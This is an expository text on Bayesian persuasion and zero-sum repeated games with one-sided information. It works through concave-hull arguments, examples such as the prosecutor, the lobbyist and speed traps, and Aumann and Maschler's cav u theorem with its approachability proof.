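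When the prior is at the edge of the domain, there may be no best set of prices. Suppose there are two states and v(p) = √p, which is concave and therefore its own hull. At a prior of 0, the sender's payoff is 0. A line that touches the graph there and is never below it would have to be vertical, because the slope of √p is infinite at 0. The wholesaler can use the line 1/(4b) + bp, which is never below √p for any b > 0. Its total cost at the prior is 1/(4b), which gets as close to 0 as desired as b increases but never reaches it.

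With finitely many states, we can avoid the problem by dropping any state with zero prior probability. But with infinitely many, as when the state can be any number in an interval, every prior is on the edge of the space of beliefs. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that the sender's best payoff still equals the lowest total cost the wholesaler can approach, provided v is bounded and upper semicontinuous. The best prices exist exactly when the hull has bounded steepness at the prior, meaning that moving from the prior to any other belief raises the hull by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far.

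Dworczak and Kolotilin also give a condition on v itself, which is useful because the hull is often what we are trying to find. If v is Lipschitz, meaning that its change between any two beliefs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, then the hull is Lipschitz too, and strong duality holds at every prior. The prosecutor's v has a jump, so it isn't Lipschitz, but with only two states he doesn't need this condition.

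## When does the informed side gain, and what does the best signal look like?

The sender can gain from a signal exactly when the concave hull of v is above v at the prior. If v is concave, its average over the posteriors is never higher than its value at the prior, so revealing nothing is best. If v is convex, spreading the posteriors further apart never lowers the sender's average payoff, so full disclosure is best. Most value functions are neither, and v is hard to graph when there are many states, so it is useful to have a test for whether the sender can gain that is based on the players' preferences.

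### Information the sender would share

Call the receiver's action at the prior the default action. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow say that there is information the sender would share if, at some belief q, he would rather have the receiver act on q than take the default action:

v(q) > sum over states k of q(k) × s(default, k)

The right side is a linear function of q, written L(q), that equals v at the prior. If no belief satisfies the inequality, L is never below v. This proves that silence is optimal, just as the line 2p was used to prove that the prosecutor's signal is optimal.

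Now suppose such a belief q exists and the receiver strictly prefers the default action at the prior. She also takes that action at every belief close enough to the prior, so v equals L there. The sender can split the prior into q, with a small probability, and a belief r close to the prior, on the opposite side from q. He gets more than L(q) at q and exactly L(r) at r. Since L is linear, its average over the two beliefs is L(prior), which is what he gets by staying silent. The split therefore gives him more on average than silence does.

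For example, the prosecutor could order a test that exposes just one of the 30 guilty defendants. Each of the other 99 would then have a 29 in 99 chance of being guilty, and the judge would acquit them as before, so the prosecutor would gain one conviction and lose nothing.

In Forges's example with four actions, whether the sender can gain depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.1, he has no information he would want to share, because v is never above 2p, his payoff from the receiver's default action j1. At a prior of 0.4, the default action is j2. If the sender privately held a belief of 3/4, j2 would give him −1/2, while the action the receiver would choose if she shared that belief would give him 1/2, so he can gain.

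With finitely many actions, the receiver is indifferent only on a set of priors of measure zero, provided no two actions give her the same payoff in every state. A sender with information he would want to share therefore almost always gains, although the gain can be tiny if the receiver has many actions. Kamenica reports a related result by Alonso and Câmara that when the players have different priors and the receiver's action depends only on her mean estimate of the state, the sender generically gains, even if her mistaken prior already favors him.

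### The lobbyist's study

When the receiver can fine-tune her action, her best choice never beats all the alternatives by a clear margin, and having information to share does not guarantee that the sender gains. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a lobbyist can commission a study whose results a politician will see before she chooses a policy between 0 and 1. The state ω, also between 0 and 1, is the best policy for society. The politician's loss is the squared distance between her policy and ω, so she sets the policy equal to m, the mean of her belief about ω. The lobbyist's loss is the squared distance between the policy and his own ideal, αω + (1 − α)ω*, where α is between 0 and 1 and ω* is above 1.

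Good news for the lobbyist always exists, because a higher m moves the policy toward his ideal. But bad news must balance it. Expanding his expected loss gives

v = (2α − 1)m² + 2(1 − α)²ω*m − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²ω*²

where E[ω²] is the expected square of the state under the posterior. No study can change the average of m or of E[ω²], and the last term is constant. Only the first term matters, and a more informative study raises the average of m² by spreading m out. Full disclosure is therefore best if α is above 1/2 and silence is best if it is below. At exactly 1/2, every study is worth the same.

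The reason is that full disclosure makes the policy move one-for-one with the state, while silence makes it not move at all. The lobbyist would like it to move by α for each unit. Here are his average losses when ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability and ω* = 2:

| α | His ideal policy if ω = 0 | His ideal policy if ω = 1 | Loss with no study | Loss with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.281 | 1.406 |
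| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.281 | 0.156 |

A slanted study never beats both extremes here, yet industry-funded studies often favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in this example. The last explanation needs no unusual assumptions. If the politician had to approve or ban a product, the lobbyist would face the same problem as the prosecutor, and a slanted study would be optimal.

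### Do closer preferences mean more communication?

In the lobbying example, raising α brings the two players' preferences closer and can change the lobbyist's best study from no disclosure to full disclosure. Lowering ω* also brings their preferences closer, but does not change the best study. With α = 3/4, full disclosure reduces the lobbyist's loss by 0.125 whether ω* is 2 or 10.

In the courtroom, closer preferences reduce communication. If the judge becomes more willing to convict and her threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the prosecutor can flag 45 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, so a flag is less informative. If her threshold falls to 0.3, he needs no investigation, because she convicts everyone by default. His payoff rises from 60 convictions to 75 and then to 100, but in the last step his gain over providing no information falls from 75 to 0. Greater agreement makes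 the receiver respond to information more as the sender would like, which encourages disclosure, but the sender also needs less information to sway her.

The shape of v is a better guide. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study when a new value function is "coarsely more convex" than an old one. The condition applies to every pair of beliefs between which the old function's chord is never below its graph. Between those beliefs, the new function's chord must also never be below its graph, and must be strictly above it wherever the old chord was strictly above the old graph. Adding a convex function to v is enough to meet this condition, and raising α does that.

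Curello and Sinander show that with two states, such a change leads the sender to choose a signal at least as informative as the old one, whatever the prior. With more states, the old and new signals can reveal different things, so neither need be more informative than the other. They find that when payoffs can depend on more than one average of the belief, the two-state conclusion holds for every prior only if the original v was concave or convex throughout.

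### Certainty and indifference

The prosecutor's best signal leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize both features.

An action is worst for the sender if it gives him less than any other action in every state. If an optimal signal leads the receiver to take such an action, she must be certain that it is right for her. If she gave some probability to a state in which she would rather do something else, the sender could gain by revealing that state when it occurred. She would then switch to an action he prefers, and he would be no worse off in the remaining cases. She needn't know the exact state, only that the action is best for her in every state that remains possible.

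Forges's example has no worst action, and its best signal never makes the receiver certain. Kamenica also notes that the best signal may not make the receiver certain when the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the least favorable one.

When the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender gains from persuasion, an optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent between at least two actions at any interior posterior, meaning one that rules out no state. If she strictly preferred one action there, the sender could improve the signal. If he would share information with that posterior as the prior, he can gain by splitting it further. If he would not, he already has the action he wants, and he can get it more often by moving the posterior slightly toward the others. The prosecutor moves the posterior this way when he adds innocent defendants to the flagged group until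 the judge is on the verge of acquitting.

This argument also requires that the sender's payoffs have no exact ties. Suppose the judge exonerates a defendant at beliefs below 0.2, drops the case between 0.2 and 0.6, and convicts from 0.6 upward. The prosecutor values any conviction and any correct exoneration at 1, and everything else at 0. At a prior of 0.4, he can get 1 in every case by producing the beliefs 0 and 0.6, but 0 and 0.8 work equally well, and at 0.8 the judge is not indifferent. If he valued exonerations at 0.99, he would want as many convictions as possible, which would require 0.6. Indifference is therefore normal, although it means that a small mistake about the receiver's threshold can make the signal fail.

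### Speed traps

The police patrols described earlier show the same two features in a signal made of actions. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses them as a metaphor for exams. A driver gains V from speeding over a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is there. She therefore slows down if the chance of an officer is at least V/K. Let the fine be twice the gain, so that this threshold is 1/2, and let 2 officers patrol 10 miles of road:

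| Patrol pattern | Chance of an officer | Miles on which drivers slow down | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over all 10 miles | 0.2 everywhere | 0 | 6V |
| Fixed posts | 1 on 2 miles, 0 on 8 | 2 | 8V |
| Random within a known 4 miles | 0.5 on 4 miles, 0 on 6 | 4 | 6V |

The message is which mile a driver is on. Under the best pattern, drivers know they are safe from tickets on the 6 miles where they speed, and they are indifferent between speeding and slowing down on the other 4. The police cannot do better, because each mile on which drivers slow down requires at least half an officer. The police need commitment, since an officer who wanted to write tickets would leave for the 6 miles where everyone speeds.

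Secrecy works better when there are many officers. With 5 of them, random patrols slow drivers down on all 10 miles, while fixed posts do so on only 5. But if drivers slowed down only when they were certain to be punished, fixed posts would be best. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires.

In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) let people differ in how much they gain from breaking the law. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If the police choose at random, 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only 25 do.

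In the general model, the police choose how intensively to check each group. The average intensity must fit their budget, and this constraint works like Bayes plausibility. The police want to minimize crime, so they look for the lowest point they can reach by averaging points on the graph of crime against intensity. They never need more than two intensities, and if the graph is convex they should treat everyone alike. Crackdowns also work only if people know about them and cannot easily move to the unwatched group.

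Eeckhout and colleagues apply the model to radar controls in a Belgian province from 2000 to 2003, which covered 6.5 million cars and produced 206,146 tickets. The police announced some controls in advance, on stretches of road that changed at random. The researchers compared speeding with and without an announcement to estimate how much a higher chance of detection deters drivers. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

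### What the receiver gets

The driver's payoff is 6V under both random patrols and the best pattern, so the police keep the whole benefit of their signal. The judge also gains nothing from the prosecutor's signal, since she is right 70% of the time with or without it.

More generally, a receiver's best expected payoff is the largest of several linear functions of p, one for each action. It is therefore convex, so free information cannot lower its average. The receiver may even gain a great deal, as when α is above 1/2 and the lobbyist's study fully reveals the state to the politician.

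This guarantee covers a Bayesian who decides alone. Two farmers might agree to share the losses from a hailstorm that will hit one of them, but a public forecast of whose farm it will hit would end the deal and could leave both worse off in expectation. Biased updating can also break the guarantee. If a judge mistook a 0.4 chance of guilt for 0.5, the prosecutor could flag 75 defendants, and the judge would reach only 55 just verdicts instead of 70. But *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that no signal can harm a receiver with the particular bias it models.

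A receiver can sometimes get more information by limiting her own choices. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) begins with a professor who praises two students equally until he hears that the department can interview only one. Suppose the judge may convict at most 45 of the 100 defendants, and the prosecutor slightly prefers convicting the guilty. If he still flagged 60, some guilty defendants would go free while innocent ones were convicted. He therefore flags the 30 guilty and only 15 innocent defendants, and the judge reaches 85 just verdicts, up from 70 without the limit.

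Su and colleagues consider a receiver who wants her action to match the state. They prove that, with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts her if two conditions hold. First, for any given action, the sender must also prefer that the state match it. Second, the limit must be loose enough that the receiver could match the state if she knew it. They also give an example with three states in which a tighter limit hurts the receiver.

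Competition between senders can help the receiver more. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), each sender wants the receiver to choose him over his rivals, so they compete by disclosing more information until they have revealed everything relevant to her payoff. Senders with identical interests can still withhold information, but in that model even a slight difference between their interests gives the receiver the entire benefit.

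## How do actions reveal and conceal information in a long repeated game?

In persuasion, the sender releases information and the receiver then acts on it. In a repeated game, these steps happen together, because the opponent learns about the state from the same actions that earn the informed player his payoff.

Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn helped bring together the theorists who studied arms control for the US disarmament agency. Besides Aumann and Maschler, the group included Gérard Debreu, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The Princeton firm Mathematica prepared the reports. *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, from 1966, was Aumann and Maschler's first. Their model combined two young theories, the theory of repeated games and Harsanyi's theory of games in which players are unsure which game they are in.

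The reports were first published in 1995, as a book. In a review of the book, the game theorist Sylvain Sorin recalls coming across the reports in 1978 under codes such as ACDA ST/80. He could not get three of them until a colleague gave him copies. By then they were already the basis of a research field.

### Three games

Each state k has a payoff matrix G(k). The informed player chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the entry is what the informed player wins and the opponent loses. If the informed player ignores his information, the two are in effect playing the average matrix, the sum of p(k) × G(k) over the states. The non-revealing value u(p) is the value of this matrix, the highest expected payoff he can guarantee by randomizing over rows.

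A player guarantees a payoff in the long game if one strategy secures it, up to any small margin, in every sufficiently long game, whatever the other player does. The long game has a value if the highest payoff the informed player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold him to.

The first two games below are Renault's, and the third is from Forges's *Games with incomplete information*. Each list gives the payoffs by column, from left to right.

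| Best policy | Row | Payoffs in state 1 | Payoffs in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | Top | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Reveal nothing | Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Reveal in part | H | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, −1 |
| | L | 2, 0, −1 | 0, 2, 1 |

When both states are equally likely, the informed player can secure these average payoffs:

| Best policy | One stage only | Long game, ignoring the secret | Long game, revealing the state | Long game, best play |
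|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Reveal in part | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the first game, the informed player never loses anything by playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, even against an opponent who knows the state. If he ignored the state, he would sometimes play the row where he can lose 1, and u(p) is −p(1 − p). The second game is the coin-tossing example from the introduction, with u(p) = p(1 − p).

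In Forges's game, if the opponent plays the left column, she loses 2 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The payoffs are reversed if she plays the center column. If she plays the right column, she loses 1 when the row matches the state (H in state 1, L in state 2) and gains 1 when it does not.

If the game lasts only one stage, the informed player matches his row to the state and expects a payoff of 1 whichever column his opponent picks. In a long game, his first match reveals the state to her. She then plays center in state 1 and left in state 2, and he gets 0 in every later stage. If he ignores the state, she plays right and he again averages 0.

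He does better by leaving her partly informed, using the earlier lottery that illustrated actions as messages. He draws H with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, otherwise draws L, and plays that row throughout. After H, her belief in state 1 is 3/4, so she loses 3/2 on average by playing left, 1/2 by playing center, and 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 by playing right. After L, the numbers are the same with left and center exchanged, so he secures 1/2 in either case.

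In general, the average matrix gives 2p in the left column and 2(1 − p) in the center column, whichever row he plays. In the right column his better row gives the distance between 2p − 1 and zero. So

u(p) = the smallest of 2p, 2(1 − p) and |2p − 1|

This is the M-shaped graph of Forges's persuasion example, although the receiver there had four actions and interests of her own.

### What the informed player can guarantee

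Aumann and Maschler proved that the long game has a value for every prior p, equal to cav u(p). The half of the proof showing that the informed player can guarantee this value is short. He takes the beliefs p_s and weights w_s that achieve the hull at p, and uses the splitting lemma to draw one of these beliefs with a lottery that depends on the state. From then on he ignores the state and plays an optimal lottery for the average matrix at p_s.

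Even an opponent who knew which p_s the informed player had drawn could not hold him below u(p_s) at any stage. His expected payoff at every stage, including the first, is therefore at least the sum of w_s × u(p_s), which is cav u(p). He does not have to give up any payoff in the early stages to send a message.

### Why he cannot get more

Following Renault, we show that the informed player cannot do better by using the secret over many stages than by a single split. Let v_T(p) be the value of the game with T stages. By the minimax theorem, the value of a finite zero-sum game is the same whether or not the opponent knows the informed player's strategy, so we can assume she knows it. She updates her belief p_t after every action and always plays the columns that are optimal in the average matrix at p_t.

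If the informed player used the same lottery over rows in every state, he would earn at most u(p_t) at that stage. He may earn more by using different lotteries in different states, but the extra is at most M times the gap between his lottery in the true state and his average lottery. Here M is the largest absolute payoff in the matrices, and the gap is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the rows.

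The expected gap equals the expected movement of the opponent's belief, summed over the states, so the informed player reveals as much information as he uses. In Forges's game, H has probability 3/4 in state 1, 1/4 in state 2 and 1/2 on average. The gap is 1/4 for each row, or 1/2 in total. The opponent's beliefs in state 1 and state 2 also move by 1/4 each, which gives the same total.

The informed player's average payoff is therefore at most the average of u(p_t) plus M times the average movement of beliefs per stage. Since u is never above its concave hull, cav u, and the opponent's beliefs average to the prior p, the average of u(p_t) is at most cav u(p).

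It remains to limit the movement. As the section on feasible beliefs showed, the expected squared changes in the probability of state k add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)), however long the game. For a given sum of squares, the changes themselves add up to most when they are all equal, so their average size over T stages is at most the square root of p(k)(1 − p(k)) ÷ T. Putting this together gives

v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × [sum over states k of √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))] ÷ √T

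In Forges's game at p = 1/2, M is 2 and the sum in brackets is 1, so the bound is 1/2 + 2/√T:

| Stages | Most he can average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.502 |

The bound is crude for short games. He can secure 1 in a single-stage game, and v_T never rises as T grows, so the formula improves on the bound v_T ≤ 1 only when T exceeds 16.

The square root arises because the squared changes in the belief can add up to at most 1/4, however long the game lasts. Suppose the informed player moves the belief by 0.01 at each stage. Each squared change is 0.0001, so he can do this for 2,500 stages. He gains at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 per stage, or 100 in all, which adds only 0.0001 to his average over a million stages. In a longer game he could make smaller moves over more stages and gain more in total, but the total grows only with the square root of T.

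This proof assumes that the opponent knows her rival's strategy, which a real opponent would not. But by the minimax theorem, she also has a strategy for the T-stage game that holds his payoff to v_T(p) without that knowledge. In an endless game she can play it for T stages, forget everything and start again. Sorin describes a refinement from the reports, in which she plays optimally for one stage, then as if in a fresh two-stage game, then a three-stage game, and so on. This holds his payoff to the limit of v_T(p), which is cav u(p), and the theorem follows.

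### How the opponent can guard against bluffing

Restarting the game repeatedly works, but it gives little idea of how a sensible opponent plays. Acting on her beliefs is risky when they depend on a guess about the informed player's plan. Suppose she expects him to draw a row once and keep playing it. After seeing H at the first stage, she mixes center and right equally from then on. This holds a player who sticks to H to 1/2 in either state. But in state 2 he could play H once as a bluff and then switch to L for good, earning 2 against center and 1 against right, an average of 3/2.

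Aumann and Maschler based the opponent's defense on David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games with vector payoffs. The opponent does not know the state, but she sees both actions, so she can work out what each stage's payoff would have been in every state. She keeps a running average of these payoffs for each state and tries to stop each average from exceeding a set limit.

The ceilings come from a line that lies on or above the hull and touches it at the prior, like the line used to certify the prosecutor's signal. Each state's ceiling is the line's height at the belief that assigns that state probability 1. If every running average stays at or below its ceiling, the informed player's expected payoff is at most the line's height at the prior, which is cav u(p). In Forges's game at p = 1/2, the line is horizontal and both ceilings are 1/2.

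When some averages exceed their ceilings, she rescales the excesses to add up to 1, treats the result as if it were a belief q, and plays optimally in the average matrix at q. Whatever row the informed player chooses, the expected next payoffs, weighted by q, then total at most u(q). This is at most the height of the line at q, which equals the ceilings weighted by q. The next stage therefore tends to push the excessive averages back down.

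For Forges's game the rule is simple. She plays center if q is above 3/4, left if it is below 1/4, and right in between. If neither average is too high, any column will do, and here she plays right. The table shows what happens if the informed player tries the bluff:

| Stage | Row | Column | Payoff if state 1 | Payoff if state 2 | Average if state 1 | Average if state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
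| 1 | H | Right | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | L | Center | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | L | Right | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | L | Left | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | L | Right | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | L | Left | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows repeat for as long as he plays L, and both averages return to 1/2 every second stage. In the long run he averages 1/2 by bluffing, the same as he could have had without bluffing.

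By Blackwell's theorem, the expected distance between the averages and their ceilings after t stages is at most 2M/√t, where M is now the length of the longest payoff vector. Multiplying the distance by t turns the averages into totals. Because of the push back toward the ceilings, the expected square of this product grows by at most 4M² per stage. It is therefore at most 4M²t after t stages, and taking the square root and dividing by t gives the bound. In Forges's game M is 2, so the expected distance after 10,000 stages is at most 0.04.

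Game theorists call this an approachability strategy because it makes the averages approach a target set. Renault credits Elon Kohlberg with showing in 1975 that it is optimal for the uninformed player. Aumann and Maschler also studied games in which she sees only a signal that may depend on the actions, so she cannot always work out the payoffs. The hull result still holds as long as u describes play that reveals nothing rather than play that ignores the state, which can differ in these games. Sorin notes that Kohlberg also found an approachability strategy for these games.

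### Does the informed player need commitment?

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow give two reasons why their problem is mathematically analogous to Aumann and Maschler's. First, the informed player's early actions don't affect his long-run average payoff, so he can use them purely as signals. Second, Aumann and Maschler focus on Nash equilibria, "which implicitly allow for commitment". Forges quotes the second reason with a "[sic]" and calls it disputable.

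She objects that the informed player, unlike the designer of a signal, is not bound by any commitment. If he plans to draw H with probability 3/4 and L with probability 1/4 in state 1, he will keep to those probabilities only if H and L are worth the same to him in that state.

In the repeated game, he has no reason to change the odds. An opponent who enforces the two ceilings limits him to at most 1/2 in each state, whatever he does. His plan averages 1/2 over the two states, so it must give him exactly 1/2 in each state, and after either row.

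The persuasion example has the same graph and the same best split, but the sender would want to change the odds. In state 1, his payoff is 2 from the message that leads to j1 and 0 from the message that leads to j4, yet the optimal signal sends the j4 message three times in four. If he saw the state and could choose freely, he would never send the j4 message in state 1, and the receiver would stop believing the j1 message.

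Kamenica and Gentzkow are right that the hull gives the payoff in both models, but equilibrium does not bind the informed player as commitment binds the sender. He keeps to his lottery because the game is zero-sum. His optimal strategy is worth as much when his opponent knows it as when she doesn't, so he would gain nothing from being able to commit. When the players' interests are not opposed, the requirement that he be indifferent restricts what he can achieve, as a later section explains.

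Persuasion also matches only the first half of the proof, which shows that the informed player can guarantee himself the value of the hull. In a single stage of Forges's game he gets more than that, but the sender in a persuasion problem can't, because the receiver acts only once, after the message.

The repeated game is slightly easier to handle than Bayesian persuasion. A small change in the belief changes every entry of the average matrix only a little, so u is always continuous. A best split therefore always exists, and the theory needs no rule for how an indifferent opponent breaks ties.

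For decades, the concave hull remained a tool for repeated games and did not lead to work on grading, policing or courtrooms, even though the same mathematics applies to them. Kamenica suggests that economists first needed a model in which someone explicitly designs the information.

### Opponents who stay for one stage

A dealer who knows more than the market about an asset may trade with a long line of investors, each of whom trades once. Sorin and Beaud (2000), in *Sequence of opponents and reduced strategies*, showed that he never does worse against them than against a single patient opponent, and sometimes does strictly better. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, later reached the same question independently and credits Sorin and Beaud.

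If every newcomer can see all past actions, the informed player still gets exactly cav u(p). The proof of the upper bound above needs hardly any change. The opponent in that proof never gave up payoff at any stage to learn, since she learned from his actions no matter how she played. A newcomer who cares only about her own stage does at least as well against him at that stage as that opponent did.

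The result changes if the opponent must give up payoff to learn. Waizmann takes the game in which it is best to reveal nothing and adds a third column, with which the opponent loses 2 in every case. Instead of seeing each other's choices directly, the players see a public signal, which reveals the row if the opponent chose the third column and is uninformative otherwise.

A patient opponent can choose the third column at random in one stage out of 100. She loses about 0.02 per stage but can monitor the informed player, so in the long run he gets p(1 − p), or 1/4 when the states are equally likely. A newcomer never chooses that column, because she would take the whole loss and only her successors would benefit. Against newcomers, the informed player can therefore match his row to the state forever without revealing anything. He earns the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 1/2 when the states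 are equally likely.

### Other ways of valuing the long run

The theorem assumes finitely many actions and players who care about the long-run average payoff. Waizmann notes that *Extensions of the Cav(u) Theorem for Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Gensbittel, 2015) covers infinite sets of actions. Other work changes how the players value payoffs over time.

This is useful partly because people rarely know exactly how patient they or their opponents are. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, considers players who give each stage a weight, where the weights add up to 1 and never increase over time. Two sets of weights are close if they nearly agree at every stage. For example, a plain average over 1,000 stages gives each stage a weight of 0.001. Discounting by 0.1% per stage gives weights that start at 0.001 and shrink toward zero, so the two sets never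 differ by more than 0.001 at any stage.

Neyman states without proof that every zero-sum repeated game with one informed player has robust optimal strategies. For any tolerance, each player has a single strategy that is optimal to within that tolerance for all sufficiently close sets of weights. The players can therefore be slightly wrong about each other's patience without losing much.

Some goals are not weighted sums of stage payoffs. An investor may care about how much profits fluctuate, and a research laboratory may care whether breakthroughs come more often than some threshold. Such goals are tail measurable, which means that changing finitely many actions never changes the payoff. The long-run average has this property, but a discounted sum does not.

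*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) proves that with any tail-measurable payoff, the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p). Here u(p) is the value of the infinite game when neither player knows the state. The informed player can achieve cav u(p), or come as close as he likes, by revealing information once, at the start.

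The opponent in the proof tracks her belief, since she can't keep running averages when there may be no stage payoffs to average. She plays a nearly optimal strategy for the game in which nobody knows the state, and she starts a new one whenever her belief has moved far enough from where it was at the last restart. Because beliefs eventually converge, she restarts only finitely often, and what happened before the last restart has no effect on the payoff.

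This strategy requires her to know the informed player's plan, and here that knowledge can be indispensable. In one of their examples, the players take turns choosing left or right forever, with these payoffs to the informed player:

| How often the players choose left | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Opponent finitely often, informed player infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
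| Both finitely often | 0 | 0 |

Let the states be equally likely. If the informed player ignores the state, he can secure only 0. His best split moves the opponent's belief in state 1 to 0 with probability 1/4 and to 2/3 with probability 3/4. At a belief of 0 he always chooses left and earns at least 1. At 2/3 he always chooses right and expects at least 0. His guarantee is therefore 1/4, the height of the hull at a belief of 1/2.

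Suppose instead that he knows the opponent's strategy. He chooses right in both states until he can predict almost surely whether she would keep choosing left forever if he kept choosing right. If she would, he keeps choosing right and gets −1 or 2, an average of 1/2. If she would not, he keeps choosing right in state 1, which gives him 0, and switches to left in state 2, which gives him at least 1 however she responds. Either way he averages at least 1/2, unless his prediction is wrong, which is unlikely.

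The opponent has no strategy that holds him below 1/2, and he has none that guarantees more than 1/4, so the game has no value. Unlike in Aumann and Maschler's game, a player here does worse if the other knows his plan. Castellon Koltun and colleagues get the same numbers when the payoffs depend on whether each player chooses left more than a tenth of the time, so the gap does not depend on the difference between "finitely" and "infinitely" often. They leave open which payoff functions guarantee that a value exists.

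## What changes when the game is short, continuous, or has secrets on both sides?

In a short game, every action the informed player takes counts toward his payoff, so he can't use his early actions purely as signals, as he could in a very long game. The simplest case to analyze is when the opponent sees his action before she replies.

### One move and one reply

Suppose the informed player picks a row, the opponent sees it and picks a column, and the game ends. If his row doesn't depend on the state, the belief stays at p, and she picks the column that is worst for him on average. The most he can get is

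u(p) = max over rows i of [min over columns j of the sum over k of p(k) × G(k)(i, j)]

If the informed player uses his information, the value of the game is exactly cav u(p). This result goes back to work by Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Shmuel Zamir in the 1970s.

The proof that he can't get more assumes, as in the long game, that the opponent knows his lottery. Row i occurs with probability w_i and leaves her with belief p_i. The best row at that belief would get him u(p_i), and row i may not be the best one, so her best reply holds him to at most u(p_i). His expected payoff is therefore at most the average of the u(p_i), weighted by the w_i, which is at most cav u(p).

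He can also secure at least the hull. He takes the posteriors that achieve it, draws one with the usual state-dependent lottery, and plays the row that is best at that posterior. If the same row is best at two posteriors, she can't tell them apart, which only makes her choice of column harder.

This result has no error term, unlike the bound for a long game, because she can learn from his action before he earns anything from his secret. In Forges's three-column game with equally likely states, he can secure 1 if the players choose simultaneously, but only 1/2, the height of the hull, if she chooses after seeing his row.

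Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, work through a zero-sum version of the beer-quiche game, a standard example of signaling. The informed player is tough or weak and orders beer or quiche. The opponent sees the order and then bullies him or defers to him. He receives these payoffs:

| Type and order | If she bullies | If she defers |
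|---|---|---|
| Tough, beer | 2 | 1 |
| Tough, quiche | 1 | 0 |
| Weak, beer | −2 | 0 |
| Weak, quiche | −1 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that he is tough. If his order reveals nothing, he does best with quiche when p is below 1/2 and with beer when it is above. This gives u(p) = 2p − 1 up to p = 1/2, then 4p − 2 up to p = 2/3, and p from there on. The graph bends upward at 1/2, so the hull follows a straight line from (0, −1) to (2/3, 2/3) instead.

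At a prior of 1/3, the height of this line is −1/6. The informed player would get −1/3 whether he revealed nothing or revealed his type. He does better by splitting the opponent's belief into 0 and 2/3, each with probability 1/2. To do this, he always orders beer if he is tough, and if he is weak he orders beer a quarter of the time and quiche otherwise. Of 12 players, 4 are tough and 8 are weak. The 4 tough players and 2 of the weak ones order beer, which leaves the opponent indifferent between bullying and deferring. The other 6 weak players order quiche, and she bullies them.

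### Several simultaneous stages

If both players choose at the same moment and the game lasts T stages, the informed player can earn something from his secret before the opponent reacts. Renault gives a recursion for the value v_T(p), the average payoff per stage under best play. Let x be the informed player's first lottery over rows, which may depend on the state, and y the opponent's lottery over columns. Then

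(T + 1) × v_{T+1}(p) = max over x, min over y, of [first-stage payoff + T × sum over i of w_i × v_T(p_i)]

As before, w_i is the probability of row i and p_i is the belief after it. The remaining stages depend on the past only through this belief. The opponent's column affects only the first-stage payoff.

Take the coin-tossing game from the introduction, in which the informed player wins 1 for Top and Left in state a or for Bottom and Right in state b. If the states are equally likely and the game has two stages, he can use his secret in the first stage or save it for the second:

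| First stage | First payoff | Second payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the row to the state | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Toss a coin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Solving the recursion shows that 3/8 is the best he can do. With three stages, the value is 1/3, which he can get by tossing a coin in the first two stages and using his secret in the last. The value is 1/2 with one stage and approaches 1/4 as the game gets longer.

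Each v_T is already concave, so taking its concave hull doesn't change it. If the opponent fixes a strategy for the whole game, the informed player's best payoff in each state doesn't depend on p. His expected payoff is the average of these payoffs weighted by p, so it is linear in p. The opponent chooses the strategy that minimizes this average, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

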